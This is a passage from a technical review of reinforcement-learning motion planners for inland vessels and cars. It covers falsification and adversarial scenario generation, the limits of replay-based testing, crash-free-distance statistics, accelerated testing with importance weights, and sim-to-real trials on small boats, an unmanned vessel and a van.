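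The validation cases came from the same generator as the training cases, which favours the 21 agents over the baseline. The baseline also had longer episodes and a different reward, so the gap can't be attributed to the choice of situations alone. Comparing the 21 agents with each other gives better evidence of the effect of that choice, because only the mix of situations varied. But there was only one agent for each mix, so small differences may be due to chance.

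The same trend appeared when Hart and Okhrin replaced the point mass with a four-wheeled robot and with a 320 m tanker. They modelled the tanker and each obstacle as a disc with a 300 m radius, so two vessels collide when their centres are 600 m apart. This distance exceeds the width of the simulated Elbe, so the tanker experiment applies to open water.

### Searching for encounters that break the rules

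Unlike a fixed distribution of risk, falsification adapts to the current policy by searching for situations in which that policy fails. Researchers also use such searches to test finished policies, but *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* describes how to feed the results back into training.

The setting is open sea with two vessels. The agent must give way in head-on, crossing and overtaking encounters, and a logical formula defines what that means. Once an encounter has lasted 60 seconds, the agent has 75 seconds to turn at least 20° and 150 seconds to end the risk of collision. Each round of training has three steps:

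1. The program generates 16 starting situations.
2. For each one, a search algorithm tries up to 320 sequences of speed and course changes for the other vessel and simulates how the current policy responds to them. It stops as soon as the policy breaks the rule.
3. The resulting situations enter a pool of 1,024, where they replace the oldest ones. The policy then trains on random draws from this pool.

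A policy trivially satisfies the formula if it never meets another vessel, so the algorithm steers the other vessel towards an encounter until one arises. It then tries to reduce the margin by which the policy complies. The other vessel must itself obey the rules, so it can't cause a violation by, for instance, turning into the agent when it should hold its course.

The researchers compared training on encounters found by three search algorithms with training on randomly generated encounters. They trained ten policies per method and tested them on 10,000 random situations and 10,000 situations from the searches. The ranges in the table cover the three algorithms.

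| Test | Random training | Training with falsification |
|---|---|---|
| **Random situations** | | |
| Agent reached its goal | 75.1% | 44.3–46.7% |
| A give-way rule applied | 21.0% | 33.1–37.6% |
| Agent complied when a rule applied | 78.3% | 89.2–90.0% |
| No violation, including runs where no rule applied | 95.7% | 96.3–96.6% |
| **Situations from the searches** | | |
| Agent complied when a rule applied | 35.9% | 71.7–73.3% |
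| No violation, including runs where no rule applied | 57.6% | 86.7–86.8% |

The rise from 78% to about 90% is not a like-for-like comparison, because the two groups of policies got into different numbers of encounters. Across all random situations, the share with a violation fell only from 4.3% to about 3.5%. The gain in the harder situations is much larger, but those situations came from the training pools of the falsification policies, so the test resembles their training far more than it resembles the training of the other policies.

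However, the agent reached its goal much less often. The researchers point to larger evasive manoeuvres and describe a trade-off between following the rules and making progress. The 20-minute limit on each simulated run may also contribute, because the goal is about 10 km away and takes almost 17 minutes to reach at the top of the preferred speed range. A vessel that makes a wide detour can therefore run out of time, even if it would have arrived safely a little later.

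The method covers only two vessels because rules written for pairs can conflict when a third vessel is present. An agent might have to hold its course for one vessel and give way to another. A search would quickly find such situations, but no policy could solve them.

### Hostile traffic on the road

Road researchers use the same idea under the name adversarial training. One program controls a nearby car and tries to make the agent fail, while the agent learns to cope:

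max over θ, min over ψ, of E[J(π_θ, ψ)]

Here π_θ is the agent's policy, ψ is the behaviour of the hostile car, and J is the agent's total discounted reward. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) explains that the attacks have to keep changing as the policy improves, because an agent that trains on a fixed set of dangerous scenes may learn only those.

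An attacker optimized only to cause collisions will soon find unavoidable ones, such as swerving into the agent from the next lane. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Attacks to Curricula* that such scenes make policies overcautious, because the agent gets a large penalty whatever it does and learns nothing about avoidance. Too much danger can also make policies overcautious when every collision is avoidable. Suppose the reward is 1 for completing a trip, −1 for crashing and 0 for standing still. If the agent crashes in 2% of trips, driving earns 0.96 on average. If it trains on scenes where it crashes 60% of the time, driving earns −0.2 on average, and the best policy is not to move. *ScenePilot* (2026) reports that a policy may learn simply to stop when adversarial fine-tuning goes on too long. Its remedy is to save versions of the policy during training and select a suitable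 one afterwards.

Mei and colleagues instead tried to remove the unsolvable scenes. They used 480 nine-second recordings from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and kept 98 for testing. A network trained to forecast traffic proposed 32 tracks for one nearby car, and their program chose one that was plausible and likely to make the car hit the agent. A rule-based driver that knew every other vehicle's future track then attempted the scenes. A scene counted as solvable if this driver avoided a crash and completed at least 85% of the route. The researchers then adjusted the network to prefer tracks that led to solvable scenes. The share of unsolvable scenes fell from about 4% to 0.1%, while the average shortest time-to-collision stayed at 0.58 seconds, so the scenes remained dangerous.

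| Training traffic | Crashes, ordinary scenes | Crashes, hostile scenes | Route completed, ordinary scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded tracks only | 18.7% | 40.3% | 73.7% |
| Hostile, unrestricted | 16.0% | 35.8% | 75.7% |
| Hostile, mostly solvable | 14.8% | 33.3% | 77.8% |
| Hostile, mostly solvable, weighted towards likely failures | 11.8% | 31.4% | 79.3% |

Removing the unsolvable scenes lowered the crash rate in ordinary scenes by only 1.2 percentage points, less than the typical variation between training runs. Choosing scenes by how likely the current policy is to fail in them helped more. A separate network predicts the probability of failure in each scene, and the program picks scenes in proportion to it. With this selection, the crash rate fell below 16% after about 564,000 training steps, compared with 950,000 for unrestricted attacks.

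No type of hostile traffic made these agents overcautious on average, since they completed more of their routes than the agent trained on recordings. But all of them still crashed in more than a tenth of ordinary nine-second scenes. The self-play agents of Cornelisse and colleagues, trained on far more scenes from the same dataset, crash much less often, and it is unclear how much training against hostile traffic would help a policy that is already that good.

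The solvability check has a flaw much like that of the constant command in Hart and Okhrin's measure. The rule-based driver brakes when it expects a collision from the front or side and accelerates when it expects one from behind, but it never swerves out of its lane. A scene that only a swerve could solve therefore counts as unsolvable, and the agent gets less practice at swerving.

Near misses need no such check, because the agent's escape proves that one was possible. According to University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026), near misses occur a thousand times more often than crashes in simulated testing, and training on both works better than training on crashes alone. The university reports a 90% improvement in safety performance at its Mcity test track but doesn't define the measure. Henry Liu, who directs Mcity, describes a "seesaw problem" in which training that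 fixes one weakness often brings back another side of it later or creates a new one.

How hard the attacks should be is a separate choice. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) describes a system called ADV-0 that chooses the hostile car's track k with probability

P(k) = exp(−J_k/τ) / Σⱼ exp(−J_j/τ)

where J_k is the agent's estimated total reward if the hostile car takes that track. The temperature τ sets how strongly the program prefers the worst case. If one track would reduce the agent's reward by 0.1 more than another, the program chooses it 2.7 times as often at τ = 0.1, but only 2% more often at τ = 5. A temperature of 0.1 worked best. Near zero, where the program always picks the worst track, the agent learned less, probably because the attacks overwhelmed it early in training. At 5, the attacks were too close to random to expose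 its weaknesses. Hart and Okhrin's agents likewise did best with a skew towards danger that still included easier situations.

ADV-0 also tested its agents on recordings of real high-risk traffic kept out of training. In simulations where the other cars could react, agents trained with ADV-0 had near misses in 63% of these scenes, compared with 90% for agents trained only on recorded traffic.

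## Testing a policy in simulation and on recorded traffic

ADV-0's near-miss rate comes from scenes the researchers selected for their danger, so it doesn't predict how often such a car would come close to a crash on an ordinary trip. Collision rates depend on where the test situations come from. Whether researchers stage encounters by hand or replay recorded traffic, they can estimate crashes per kilometre only if they know how often each situation occurs on real roads or rivers.

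### Eighteen staged encounters

Waltz and colleagues tested their planning policy on six kinds of encounter, each staged on a straight reach and in two bends, for a total of 18 tests. On the straight reach they also ran a potential-field planner, after tuning its settings on the same six encounters. The table shows their results converted to metres. The closest distance is measured from the edge of the agent's ship domain to the midpoint of the nearest other ship, so zero would count as a collision.

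| Encounter (agent at 3 m/s) | Closest distance: policy | Potential field | Average distance from route: policy | Potential field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking a convoy at 1.5 m/s | 77 m | 28 m | 61 m | 37 m |
| Overtaking a ship that is overtaking another | 73 m | 41 m | 33 m | 25 m |
| Overtaking with oncoming traffic | 36 m | 27 m | 24 m | 22 m |
| Overtaking an overtaker with oncoming traffic | 40 m | 42 m | 32 m | 29 m |
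| Being overtaken at 4.5 m/s | 116 m | 59 m | 25 m | 11 m |
| Passing stationary obstacles | 47 m | 38 m | 51 m | 55 m |
| Average | 65 m | 39 m | 38 m | 30 m |

Neither planner collided. The policy's average closest distance was 65% larger than the potential field's, mostly because of encounters with plenty of room. In the two encounters with oncoming traffic, its average lead was only 9%, and in one of them the potential field kept slightly further away. The policy also strayed further from the route in every encounter except the one with stationary obstacles. This partly reflects the reward weights, which determine how much detour extra clearance is worth.

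Waltz and colleagues also report that the policy needed about a seventh of the potential field's steering effort, measured as a share of each planner's largest permitted heading change, which was 10° for the policy and 2° for the potential field. In degrees, the policy averaged about 0.6° per step and the potential field about 0.8°, a much smaller difference.

The policy handled the bends without changes, whereas the potential field would have needed new settings there. The encounters with stationary obstacles are also good evidence of generalisation, because training included none. The moving ships, however, followed the same script as in training, so the other five encounters show little about how the policy would handle crews who behave differently. The researchers also tested only one of their ten trained policies, with a single run per encounter.

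Staged encounters are most useful for comparing planners under identical conditions and for checking specific manoeuvres. They can't be used to estimate a collision rate. Even if the 18 encounters had been a random sample of real traffic, completing all of them without a collision would only rule out, with 95% confidence, a collision rate above 15% per encounter.

### The lower Elbe on a stormy day

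For a more realistic test, Waltz and colleagues ran the planning and rudder policies together on the lower Elbe, from the Tinsdal lighthouse near Hamburg to the estuary near Cuxhaven. The other ships repeated their AIS tracks from 29 January 2022, when storm Malik was passing over the region. The agent made the trip at 3, 4 and 5 m/s, although it had trained at around 3 m/s.

The vessel mostly stayed within 40 m of its route and strayed at most about 200 m, in a fairway 600 to 2,000 m wide. The deviations grew only slightly with speed, and the plotted avoidance manoeuvres succeeded at all three speeds.

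The storm test was less demanding than it sounds, at least for the currents. These came from a global ocean model with a grid spacing of one twelfth of a degree, or about 9 km from north to south, which is too coarse to show how a tidal current varies across a river less than 2 km wide.

The agent collided in rare cases, which Waltz and colleagues attribute to the replayed ships being unable to give way. In their example, a faster ship turns to starboard while alongside the agent.

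This explanation is plausible. A recorded ship may have turned at that spot because nobody was there, and its crew would have waited if the agent had been alongside. A replayed ship also cannot keep clear of the agent when overtaking it, as an overtaking vessel must, and the agent depends on this more often the slower it sails.

But this explanation would fit any collision in a replay test, including one caused by the agent's bad decision. The researchers don't report the number of collisions or who was overtaking whom, and their example is hypothetical. If the agent ran into a slower ship from behind, the other crew's inability to react would do little to excuse the collision.

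Replay can also hide mistakes. If the agent overtakes a barge and cuts back in 30 m ahead of its bow, a real crew might reverse the engine or turn towards the bank, and could run aground or hit a third vessel. The replayed barge keeps to its recorded track, so if the two hulls miss each other, the test counts the pass as safe.

Two extra runs per collision would help to sort the collisions by cause. In the first, a program would search for a series of heading changes that would have kept the agent clear of the recorded track. If it found one, the agent could have avoided the collision. In the second, the other ship would leave its recorded track and follow the avoidance script from training as soon as the agent came near. If the two still collided, replay alone could not explain the collision.

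### Replay and reactive traffic on roads

Road researchers have made the second kind of comparison. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets four existing driving systems steer through three-dimensional models of recorded street scenes. The other cars either repeat their recorded tracks or follow them until something blocks the way and then brake according to the IDM formula. *Apollo World* (2026) describes a similar comparison in another simulator. *REINS* (2026) compares a new motion planner with an older one, Plan-R1, on recorded highway traffic, with and without cars that switch to the IDM near the tested car.

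| Test | Recorded tracks | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: collisions not caused by the tested car, in 656 episodes | 195 | 9 |
| Li and colleagues: collisions caused by the tested car, in 656 episodes | 113 | 139 |
| *Apollo World*: share of ordinary scenes with a collision | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| *REINS*: collision rate of the new planner | 6.1% | 6.9% |
| *REINS*: collision rate of Plan-R1 | 12.8% | 15.4% |

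The first and third rows support Waltz and colleagues' explanation, since most collisions in those replay tests disappeared once the other cars could brake. That explanation cannot be assumed in every case, because more than a third of the replay collisions in the second row were the tested car's own fault.

The number of such collisions rose in reactive traffic, but the increase was not statistically significant. One likely reason for the rise is that a replayed car that hits the tested car ends the episode before the tested car can make a mistake of its own. The rule for assigning fault is also crude. Li and colleagues blame the tested car unless it is stationary or a faster vehicle hits it from behind, so they blame it even when a replayed car drifts into its side as it drives.

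On the highway, replay overstated the performance of both planners. The paper doesn't explain why, but the result shows that replay can either overstate or understate performance, so researchers can't simply subtract the error.

Results with reactive traffic depend on how that traffic is assumed to behave. In a set of dense scenes, *Apollo World* reports that the same car had a collision rate of 3.8% with the default traffic, 2.1% with the most cautious traffic and 15.6% with the most aggressive. A collision rate from such a simulator therefore means little unless the researchers also show that their simulated traffic is as aggressive as real traffic.

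Traffic models that move realistically don't necessarily react realistically. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) compares learned traffic models when the tested car departs from the recording. All of them caused far fewer collisions with the car than replayed traffic did, but one model reacted better to it than another that reproduced the recorded tracks more accurately. Learned traffic can also crash on its own. Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) note that in two leading imitation models, simulated road users collided in 5 to 6% of scenes, each only seconds long. With traffic like that, an engineer has to check after every crash whether the policy or the simulator was at fault.

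When a policy steers from camera images, the simulator also has to draw what the car would have seen from places where the recording car never was. Li and colleagues tested such images with a standard detection score, which runs from 0 to 1. One driving system scored 0.38 on real photographs, 0.27 on images drawn from the recorded path and 0.24 on images drawn 3 m to the side. Their simulator marks a step as trustworthy only while the car stays close enough to the recorded path for its detection to remain reliable. This criterion compares drawn images only with other drawn images, so it misses the larger loss, from 0.38 to 0.27, which occurs before the car has left the path.

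### Following a recorded car

Replay works much better when the recorded vehicle has little reason to react. A driver seldom responds to the car behind, so researchers can replay a leading car and let a policy follow it. Hart, Okhrin and Treiber (2021) did this in *Formulation and validation of a car-following model based on deep reinforcement learning*, using recordings from Naples of instrumented cars driving in a line on urban and suburban roads.

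The policy uses two small trained networks, one for driving on an empty road and one for following a leader, and the car applies the lower of their two accelerations. The car-following network receives the car's speed and acceleration, the gap to the leader and the difference in speed. It can brake at up to 9 m/s². Its reward is highest at a desired gap that grows with speed, and falls when the car closes in so fast that comfortable braking would no longer be enough, or when the acceleration changes abruptly.

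The follower was trained behind only simulated leaders. A random process generated the leader's speed, which varied around 7.5 m/s and sometimes dropped to zero. The best version came after about 8,900 episodes of 50 seconds, or roughly 124 hours of driving.

In an artificial emergency-stop test, the leader braked at 9 m/s² to a standstill. The follower stopped behind it without a collision and braked at no more than about 5 m/s².

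Five simulated copies of the follower drove in a line behind a lead car recorded in Naples. Each copy accelerated and braked more gently than the one ahead of it, and the first three drove more smoothly than the three human drivers in the original experiment. But the simulated cars measured everything perfectly and carried out each command instantly, which no human driver or real car can do.

To compare the policy with the IDM, the researchers fitted the IDM's five parameters to the gaps kept by the first human follower. They then used the same parameters in the policy's reward and retrained the policy, still with random leaders. The policy's summed squared error in the logarithmic gap was 389, compared with 418 for the IDM. The policy also collected about 2% more reward than the IDM.

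The policy's lower error is surprising because the researchers had fitted the IDM to minimise that error, while the policy's only information about the human driver was five numbers. But the difference is only 7%, and it comes from one human follower, whose data had also been used to estimate the parameters. One fitted parameter is a desired speed of 33.7 m/s (121 km/h), which is implausibly high for a city road. Drivers rarely reach their desired speed in dense traffic, so the data contain little information about it.

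The policy and the IDM, both with standard parameters, each followed 15 recorded leaders. The policy's time-to-collision never fell below 1.99 seconds, and the IDM's never fell below 2.04. The policy's was higher most of the time, but the IDM kept a slightly longer gap and so did a little better at the most dangerous moment, when a leader braked to a stop at about 6 m/s².

These results cover ordinary city driving and one kind of emergency. The recordings contain no car that cuts in between leader and follower. They also contain few critical moments, which affects both testing and training. *Towards robust car-following based on deep reinforcement learning* (2024) reports that policies trained on real driving data can collide in emergencies that the data hardly include, while a policy trained with random leaders had no accidents even when the leader braked fully. Hart (2025), in *Robustness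 of reinforcement learning based autonomous driving technologies*, found the same weakness in obstacle avoidance. A policy with this weakness would probably pass a test that used only more recordings of the same kind.

### The statistics of crash-free distance

Someone who wants to show that a car rarely crashes could simply drive it for a long time. The distance required follows from a short calculation. Suppose crashes occur independently of one another at a constant rate of λ per kilometre. The probability of driving n kilometres without a crash is then

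P(no crash) = e^(−λn)

If this probability is below 5%, a crash-free drive would have been a surprise, and we can reject the rate λ with 95% confidence. The largest rate that we can't reject satisfies

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

After 100,000 km without a crash, the true crash rate could still be as high as three per 100,000 km.

Cornelisse and colleagues cite a human baseline of 800,000 km per police-reported crash in the United States. To show that a car crashes less often than that, its makers would need 3 × 800,000 km, or 2.4 million km, without a single such crash. A safe car can easily fail this test. If it crashes half as often as humans, it still has a 78% chance of at least one crash in that distance. Its makers can improve the odds by planning a longer test that allows for a few crashes:

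| Crashes allowed | Distance needed | Chance that a car twice as safe as humans passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 million km | 22% |
| 1 | 3.8 million km | 31% |
| 2 | 5.0 million km | 39% |

They have to fix the distance in advance. If they could keep driving until the numbers looked good, the 95% would no longer hold.

The crash-free distance required also depends on which crashes count and where the car drives. For San Francisco, Cornelisse and colleagues cite a human figure of one crash per 24,800 km, which is 32 times as frequent. Against that figure, 74,400 crash-free kilometres in the same city would be enough. Strictly speaking, the count restarts whenever engineers change the policy.

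The Elbe test is far smaller. Its three trips along a route of roughly 90 km add up to about 270 km. Even without any collisions, they would only have ruled out collision rates above one per 90 km.

At the speed of its training run, the Gigaflow simulator covers 2.4 million km in about 20 minutes. But the 3/n rule applies only to the traffic that the car met, and simulated traffic may be far safer or far more dangerous than real traffic. Simulating more kilometres reduces the statistical uncertainty but not the error from this difference.

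### Making rare events frequent

Most kilometres are uneventful, so an ordinary test spends nearly all its time on them. Accelerated testing makes dangerous events more frequent than they are in reality, then uses importance weights to correct the result.

Let p(x) be the probability of situation x in real traffic, q(x) its probability in the test, and C(x) the probability that the car crashes in it. The real crash rate per encounter is

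Σ p(x) · C(x) = Σ q(x) · C(x) · p(x)/q(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the test situations in which each crash counts with the weight p(x)/q(x).

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously in one of 10,000 encounters, and the tested car crashes in 5% of those cases. Its crash rate is then five per million encounters, and an ordinary test would need about five million encounters to see 25 crashes. If half of the test encounters are dangerous cut-ins instead, the tested car meets about 500 cut-ins in 1,000 encounters and crashes about 25 times. Each crash has the weight 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 25 × 0.0002/1,000, again five per million. The accelerated test is about as precise as the ordinary one and needs 1/5,000 as many encounters.

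Feng and colleagues developed this idea in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). They trained the surrounding cars through reinforcement learning to provoke the tested car. A trip has many steps, and its weight is the product of the weights at every step:

w = ∏ p(uₜ | sₜ) / q(uₜ | sₜ)

where uₜ is what a surrounding car does in situation sₜ. If the surrounding cars behave unusually at every step, these products vary wildly and a few trips dominate the estimate. Feng and colleagues' cars therefore drive normally most of the time, which gives a factor of 1, and depart from normal driving only at critical moments. Training also discards the uneventful steps and learns from the critical ones, hence the word "dense". They reported tests 1,000 to 100,000 times as fast as ordinary driving.

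Unlike the hostile traffic used for training, which exposes failures but gives no crash rate, this method estimates the crash rate. To use it, the researchers must know p. If dangerous cut-ins are three times as common as the researchers assume, the true crash rate is three times the estimate. Liu and Feng's curse of rarity applies here too, because the events whose frequency matters most have the least data.

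Accelerated tests can also miss weaknesses that nobody thought to provoke. Suppose the car in the example also crashes once in a million ordinary encounters, perhaps because of a software fault. The 500 ordinary encounters in the test will almost certainly not include such a crash. If one does, the crash has a weight of about 2, and the estimate rises to more than 300 times the true rate.

*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses dense reinforcement learning to build test traffic that adapts to the vehicle under test. *Dynasto* (2026) trains a hostile car on a simulated two-lane highway and excludes crashes forced by implausible attacks. To judge plausibility, it compares the distance between the two cars with a safe distance that depends on how hard each can brake. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous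 Vehicles* (2026) also considers who was responsible for a crash. Such filters make the failures more useful to engineers, but they depend on their designers' judgment of what is plausible.

### A missing baseline for barges

The inland studies don't report how far human skippers sail between accidents, so they have no figure comparable to the 800,000 km for American roads. Waltz and colleagues cite earlier research showing that inland shipping has low accident rates compared with other modes of transport. They also cite figures showing that human failure caused 58% of accidents in Austria and 19% in Serbia between the early 2000s and 2017. The threefold difference between two countries on the same river may be due as much to how the authorities classify accidents as to the skippers.

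Calculating a collision rate for inland vessels requires the number of collisions and the distance sailed. Collisions between these vessels are few, and accident statistics mix them with groundings and damage to bridges and locks. Researchers would have to reconstruct the distance from AIS tracks. A single average would also be of little use, because the risks per kilometre on a straight canal differ from those on a winding river with a strong current.

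Even with a baseline collision rate for human crews, a test on the water would take too long. If that rate were one collision per million kilometres, a barge at 3 m/s would have to sail nonstop for 32 years to cover the required three million kilometres.

Encounters would be a better unit than kilometres, since a barge can sail for hours without meeting another vessel. AIS data could also allow a comparison with human crews that doesn't depend on collisions. Waltz and colleagues had a full day of tracks from the lower Elbe, and could have compared the real ships' passing distances with the agent's in the same water.

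Their training simulator could also be used for accelerated testing. In it, 20% of ships take no avoiding action, a share the researchers chose for training and did not measure. If AIS data showed that the real share was 1%, each encounter with such a ship would get a weight of 0.01/0.2 = 0.05, and each encounter with a ship that does react would get a weight of 0.99/0.8, or about 1.24. AIS tracks alone may not be enough to determine the real share, because a ship that holds its course may be ignoring the rules or may have priority.

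## Trials on real vessels and cars

No simulated test can reveal an error that the training simulator and the test simulator share. The loss of performance when a policy trained in simulation runs on a real vehicle is called the sim-to-real gap. Researchers can measure it by repeating the same test in both places, as Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception*, did with a small boat:

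G = (1/n) · Σ |Ψ_sim,i − Ψ_real,i|

Ψ is any score, such as the time taken to reach a target, and n is the number of paired runs. Because of the absolute value, a boat that does better on the water than in simulation also has a gap.

Most of the evidence from physical vehicles concerns steering. The few trials that involved other ships or cars were small, and only some included counts of runs and interventions.

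### Steering a small boat to a target

Batista's group, at Georgia Tech's European campus in Metz, France, trained a policy to steer a Kingfisher, a catamaran 1.35 m long that weighs 36 kg, over floating bottles and catch them in a net between its hulls. There were no obstacles or other traffic. The boat steers by running its two thrusters at different strengths. The policy commands both thrusters directly, so no conventional controller corrects its mistakes.

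The group used two common methods to prepare the policy for the real boat. System identification means measuring the vehicle and putting the measurements into the simulator. For example, the researchers held the boat in place and recorded how hard it pulled at each thruster command. Domain randomisation means varying the simulator's properties during training, so that the policy maximises

E_ξ[J(π, ξ)]

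where ξ is a random draw of properties such as drag, thrust, wind and sensor error, and J(π, ξ) is the expected discounted reward for a boat with those properties. The policy isn't told ξ, so it has to steer in a way that works across the whole range. If the real boat falls within that range, it is just one more variant.

In *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surface Vehicle Control*, Batista, Aravecchia and colleagues (2025) randomised the boat's centre of mass by up to 10 cm, thruster force by up to 50% and one poorly known drag value by up to 100%. Training with 2,048 simulated boats at once took about ten minutes on one graphics processor.

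They then compared the policy with model predictive control (MPC) on the water. Each controller steered the boat both normally and with an uneven load, a 4 kg weight on the right side and a trailing net of bottles attached off-centre. Wind also moved the boat, at up to 0.34 m/s when it was idle, about a fifth of its top speed.

| Average per target | Learned policy: normal | Learned policy: loaded | MPC: normal | MPC: loaded |
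|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per metre | 1.09 s | 1.25 s | 1.18 s | 1.35 s |
| Extra distance over a straight line | 0.25 m | 0.16 m | 0.70 m | 0.78 m |
| Thruster effort per metre | 28.6 | 36.2 | 33.5 | 36.5 |

The load slowed the boat by 14% under the policy and 15% under MPC. The policy kept a straighter path, but its effort rose by 27%, against 9% for MPC. The MPC used a simplified model of the boat's drag and did not estimate the load, so the comparison is weak evidence about more advanced versions that do.

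The policy's one clear weakness was reaching targets that were close but far to one side. The boat had to turn almost on the spot, and it overshot much more on the water than in simulation. The researchers could not tell from the boat's motion whether the drag, the inertia or the thrusters caused the overshoot. Using an oscilloscope, they found that a microcontroller on the boat limited how fast the thruster commands could change, so going from full reverse to full ahead took about two seconds.

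The thrusters' delay explains the overshoot. If the policy reverses both thrusters while the boat is rotating at 30° per second, they take about a second just to reach zero thrust, and the boat turns roughly another 30° in that time. The wide randomisation did not help because it varied the thrusters' strength but not their delay.

### What the thruster delay cost

For the 2026 study, Batista and colleagues built the delay into the simulator and gave the policy its own previous commands as extra inputs. They also narrowed the randomisation, varying thruster force by 10% and fixing drag at its measured values.

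Before going on the water, the researchers tested the policy in a second simulator with independently written physics, to check that it had not just learned the peculiarities of the first. They then tested 15 targets under 14 conditions, once in the second simulator and once on the boat, which gave 210 runs in each. A program supplied the target positions that the camera would have reported, so both sets of runs had the same inputs. A run succeeded if the boat passed within 15 cm of the target on its first approach.

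| Condition | Successes in simulation | Successes on the water |
|---|---|---|
| No added disturbance | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| 5.2 kg load, 20 cm off-centre | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Target position wrong by up to 50 pixels in the camera image | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Right thruster loses half its command | 15 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Policy trained without the thruster delay | 14 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
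| Same policy, with positions arriving 0.1 seconds late | 10 of 15 | 9 of 15 |

The policy trained without the delay swung from side to side. On average it turned through an extra 123° per target, compared with 10° for the policy trained with the delay, and it used about twice the effort. The policy trained with the delay coped with losing half the thrust on one side, although its training had covered losses of only 10%. A weak thruster shows up in the boat's motion at once, so the policy can keep correcting for it, whereas a delay makes the correction come too late.

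The gap between simulation and the water was small where the model was accurate. Without disturbances, the boat passed on average 4 cm from the target on the water and 2 cm in simulation. The difference was mainly that the boat used more effort on the water. For example, with a 5.2 kg load 10 cm off-centre, it used 41 units per metre on the water and 36 in simulation.

A working barge has a much longer delay of this kind. In CESNI's example, reversing the engines takes 16 seconds. The Kingfisher results suggest that engineers should measure such delays before randomizing other parts of the simulation. However, the Kingfisher is a 36 kg catamaran that can spin in place, so its results don't show how well a policy would steer a loaded hull.

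In the last set of trials, a real camera located the bottles in areas of up to 450 m². The boat caught 35 of 40 bottles unaided, and an operator recovered the other five, which had drifted out of the search area. Simple hand-written rules chose which bottle to pursue, so these five failures are not evidence against the learned steering.

*How To Train Your HERON* (2021) describes a small boat that used a learned policy to follow a shoreline for 2.2 km with a swimming board and fin attached to increase its drag. The boat was slower than usual but kept a similar distance from the shore and needed no help. Batista and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which a learned controller tracked a set path on a river more accurately than a form of MPC.

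### Encounters with other ships

Early trials of learned collision avoidance used scale models. *Automatic collision avoidance of multiple ships based on deep Q-learning* (Shen, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) tested its method with three self-propelled model ships. Deep Q-learning trains a network to estimate the value of each of a few possible actions, and the ship takes the one with the highest estimate. The researchers represented navigation rules and human experience as lines and polygons that limit where a ship may go.

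The shipping company NYK (2020) reports a trial in Osaka Bay in December 2020, in which its group companies connected a system trained by deep reinforcement learning to the Fukae Maru, a Kobe University training ship about 50 m long. The system used radar and AIS to choose a course, and the existing autopilot steered the ship. Experienced operators had already assessed the system in a ship-handling simulator. NYK says the trial confirmed how the ship avoided other vessels and obstacles, but does not report how many encounters, interventions or failures there were.

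*Sim2Sea* (Cui, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a trial among ordinary ships. The researchers put a policy trained only in simulation on a 17-ton unmanned vessel with twin water jets. It travelled at a fixed 10 knots (5.1 m/s), and a qualified operator on board could take control at any time. Cui and colleagues believe that nobody had previously succeeded in such a trial with so large a vessel. NYK's trial took place more than five years earlier on a much larger ship, so the claim can hold only under a narrow definition, such as one limited to unmanned vessels.

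Once a second, the policy chooses one of 18 heading changes, about 20° apart. A conventional PID controller turns the chosen heading into rudder and throttle commands. Separating the two also helps with transfer, because training requires only a rough model of how the vessel responds, and engineers can retune the controller for a new hull without retraining the policy.

The policy receives the same kind of top-down picture, centred on the vessel, in simulation and at sea. A program draws the coastline from a chart and adds other vessels from AIS and radar, so the policy does not have to process unfamiliar camera images.

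Cui and colleagues randomised mainly the sea current, which they modelled as

v_current = A · f(t) · d_main + ε · d_random(t)

At the start of each episode, the program draws a main direction d_main and a peak strength A. The factor f(t) then varies between 0.8 and 1, and the last term adds a small random disturbance. The policy also receives a series of past observations, from which it can estimate how the current is moving the vessel.

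Before the policy chooses a heading, another program blocks any that would make the vessel hit something within a set time, such as five control steps, assuming everything moves in a straight line. At one step per second, five steps cover about 26 m.

In simulation, each test had three fixed and three moving obstacles in a 2 km by 2 km area. The moving obstacles followed set loops at constant speed and did not react to the vessel. The policy reached its goal in 93% of runs along a coast and 90% of runs into a port, which is consistent with 28 and 27 successes in 30 runs. A velocity-obstacle planner, which uses no learning, reached the goal in 70% and 67% of runs, respectively.

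At sea, Cui and colleagues report smooth trips without collisions. They don't name the waters or give the number of runs, encounters or operator takeovers, so there is no success rate to compare with the simulated one. The other ships were real, and the vessel detected them through AIS, but the coastline and fixed obstacles existed only on the chart. The trial therefore tested steering in real wind and current, but not how the vessel handles the pull of a real bank or whether it can detect uncharted obstacles.

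In these trials, a policy trained without randomisation zigzagged rapidly. A policy without past observations steered erratically and collided. The heading filter was running but did not prevent the collision because it ignores the vessel's momentum. Virtual obstacles made it possible to observe such a failure without damaging the vessel.

The reward covered progress, time, collisions and closeness to obstacles, but not the COLREGs. The vessel could therefore complete a trip successfully while passing other ships on the wrong side.

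### A van in Madison

Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Real-AD*, moved two driving policies from the CARLA simulator to a full-size electric Ford E-Transit van. Both policies were trained with rewards that came partly from vision-language models, which relate images to text. For VLM-RL, the model compares each scene with written descriptions of good and bad driving. DriveVLM-RL adds a larger model that judges the scene whenever a detector finds a hazard such as a pedestrian. The vision-language models are used only in training, so the van runs only the small policy network.

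In CARLA, the original policies receive a perfect top-down map of their surroundings and output steering and throttle commands. The van has no such map and responds differently to the same commands, so Huang and colleagues replaced both the input and output interfaces.

**Commands.** The policy now outputs a desired speed and a curvature κ, which is one divided by the turning radius. A PID controller holds the speed, and the steering angle follows from the kinematic bicycle model:

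δ = arctan(L · κ)

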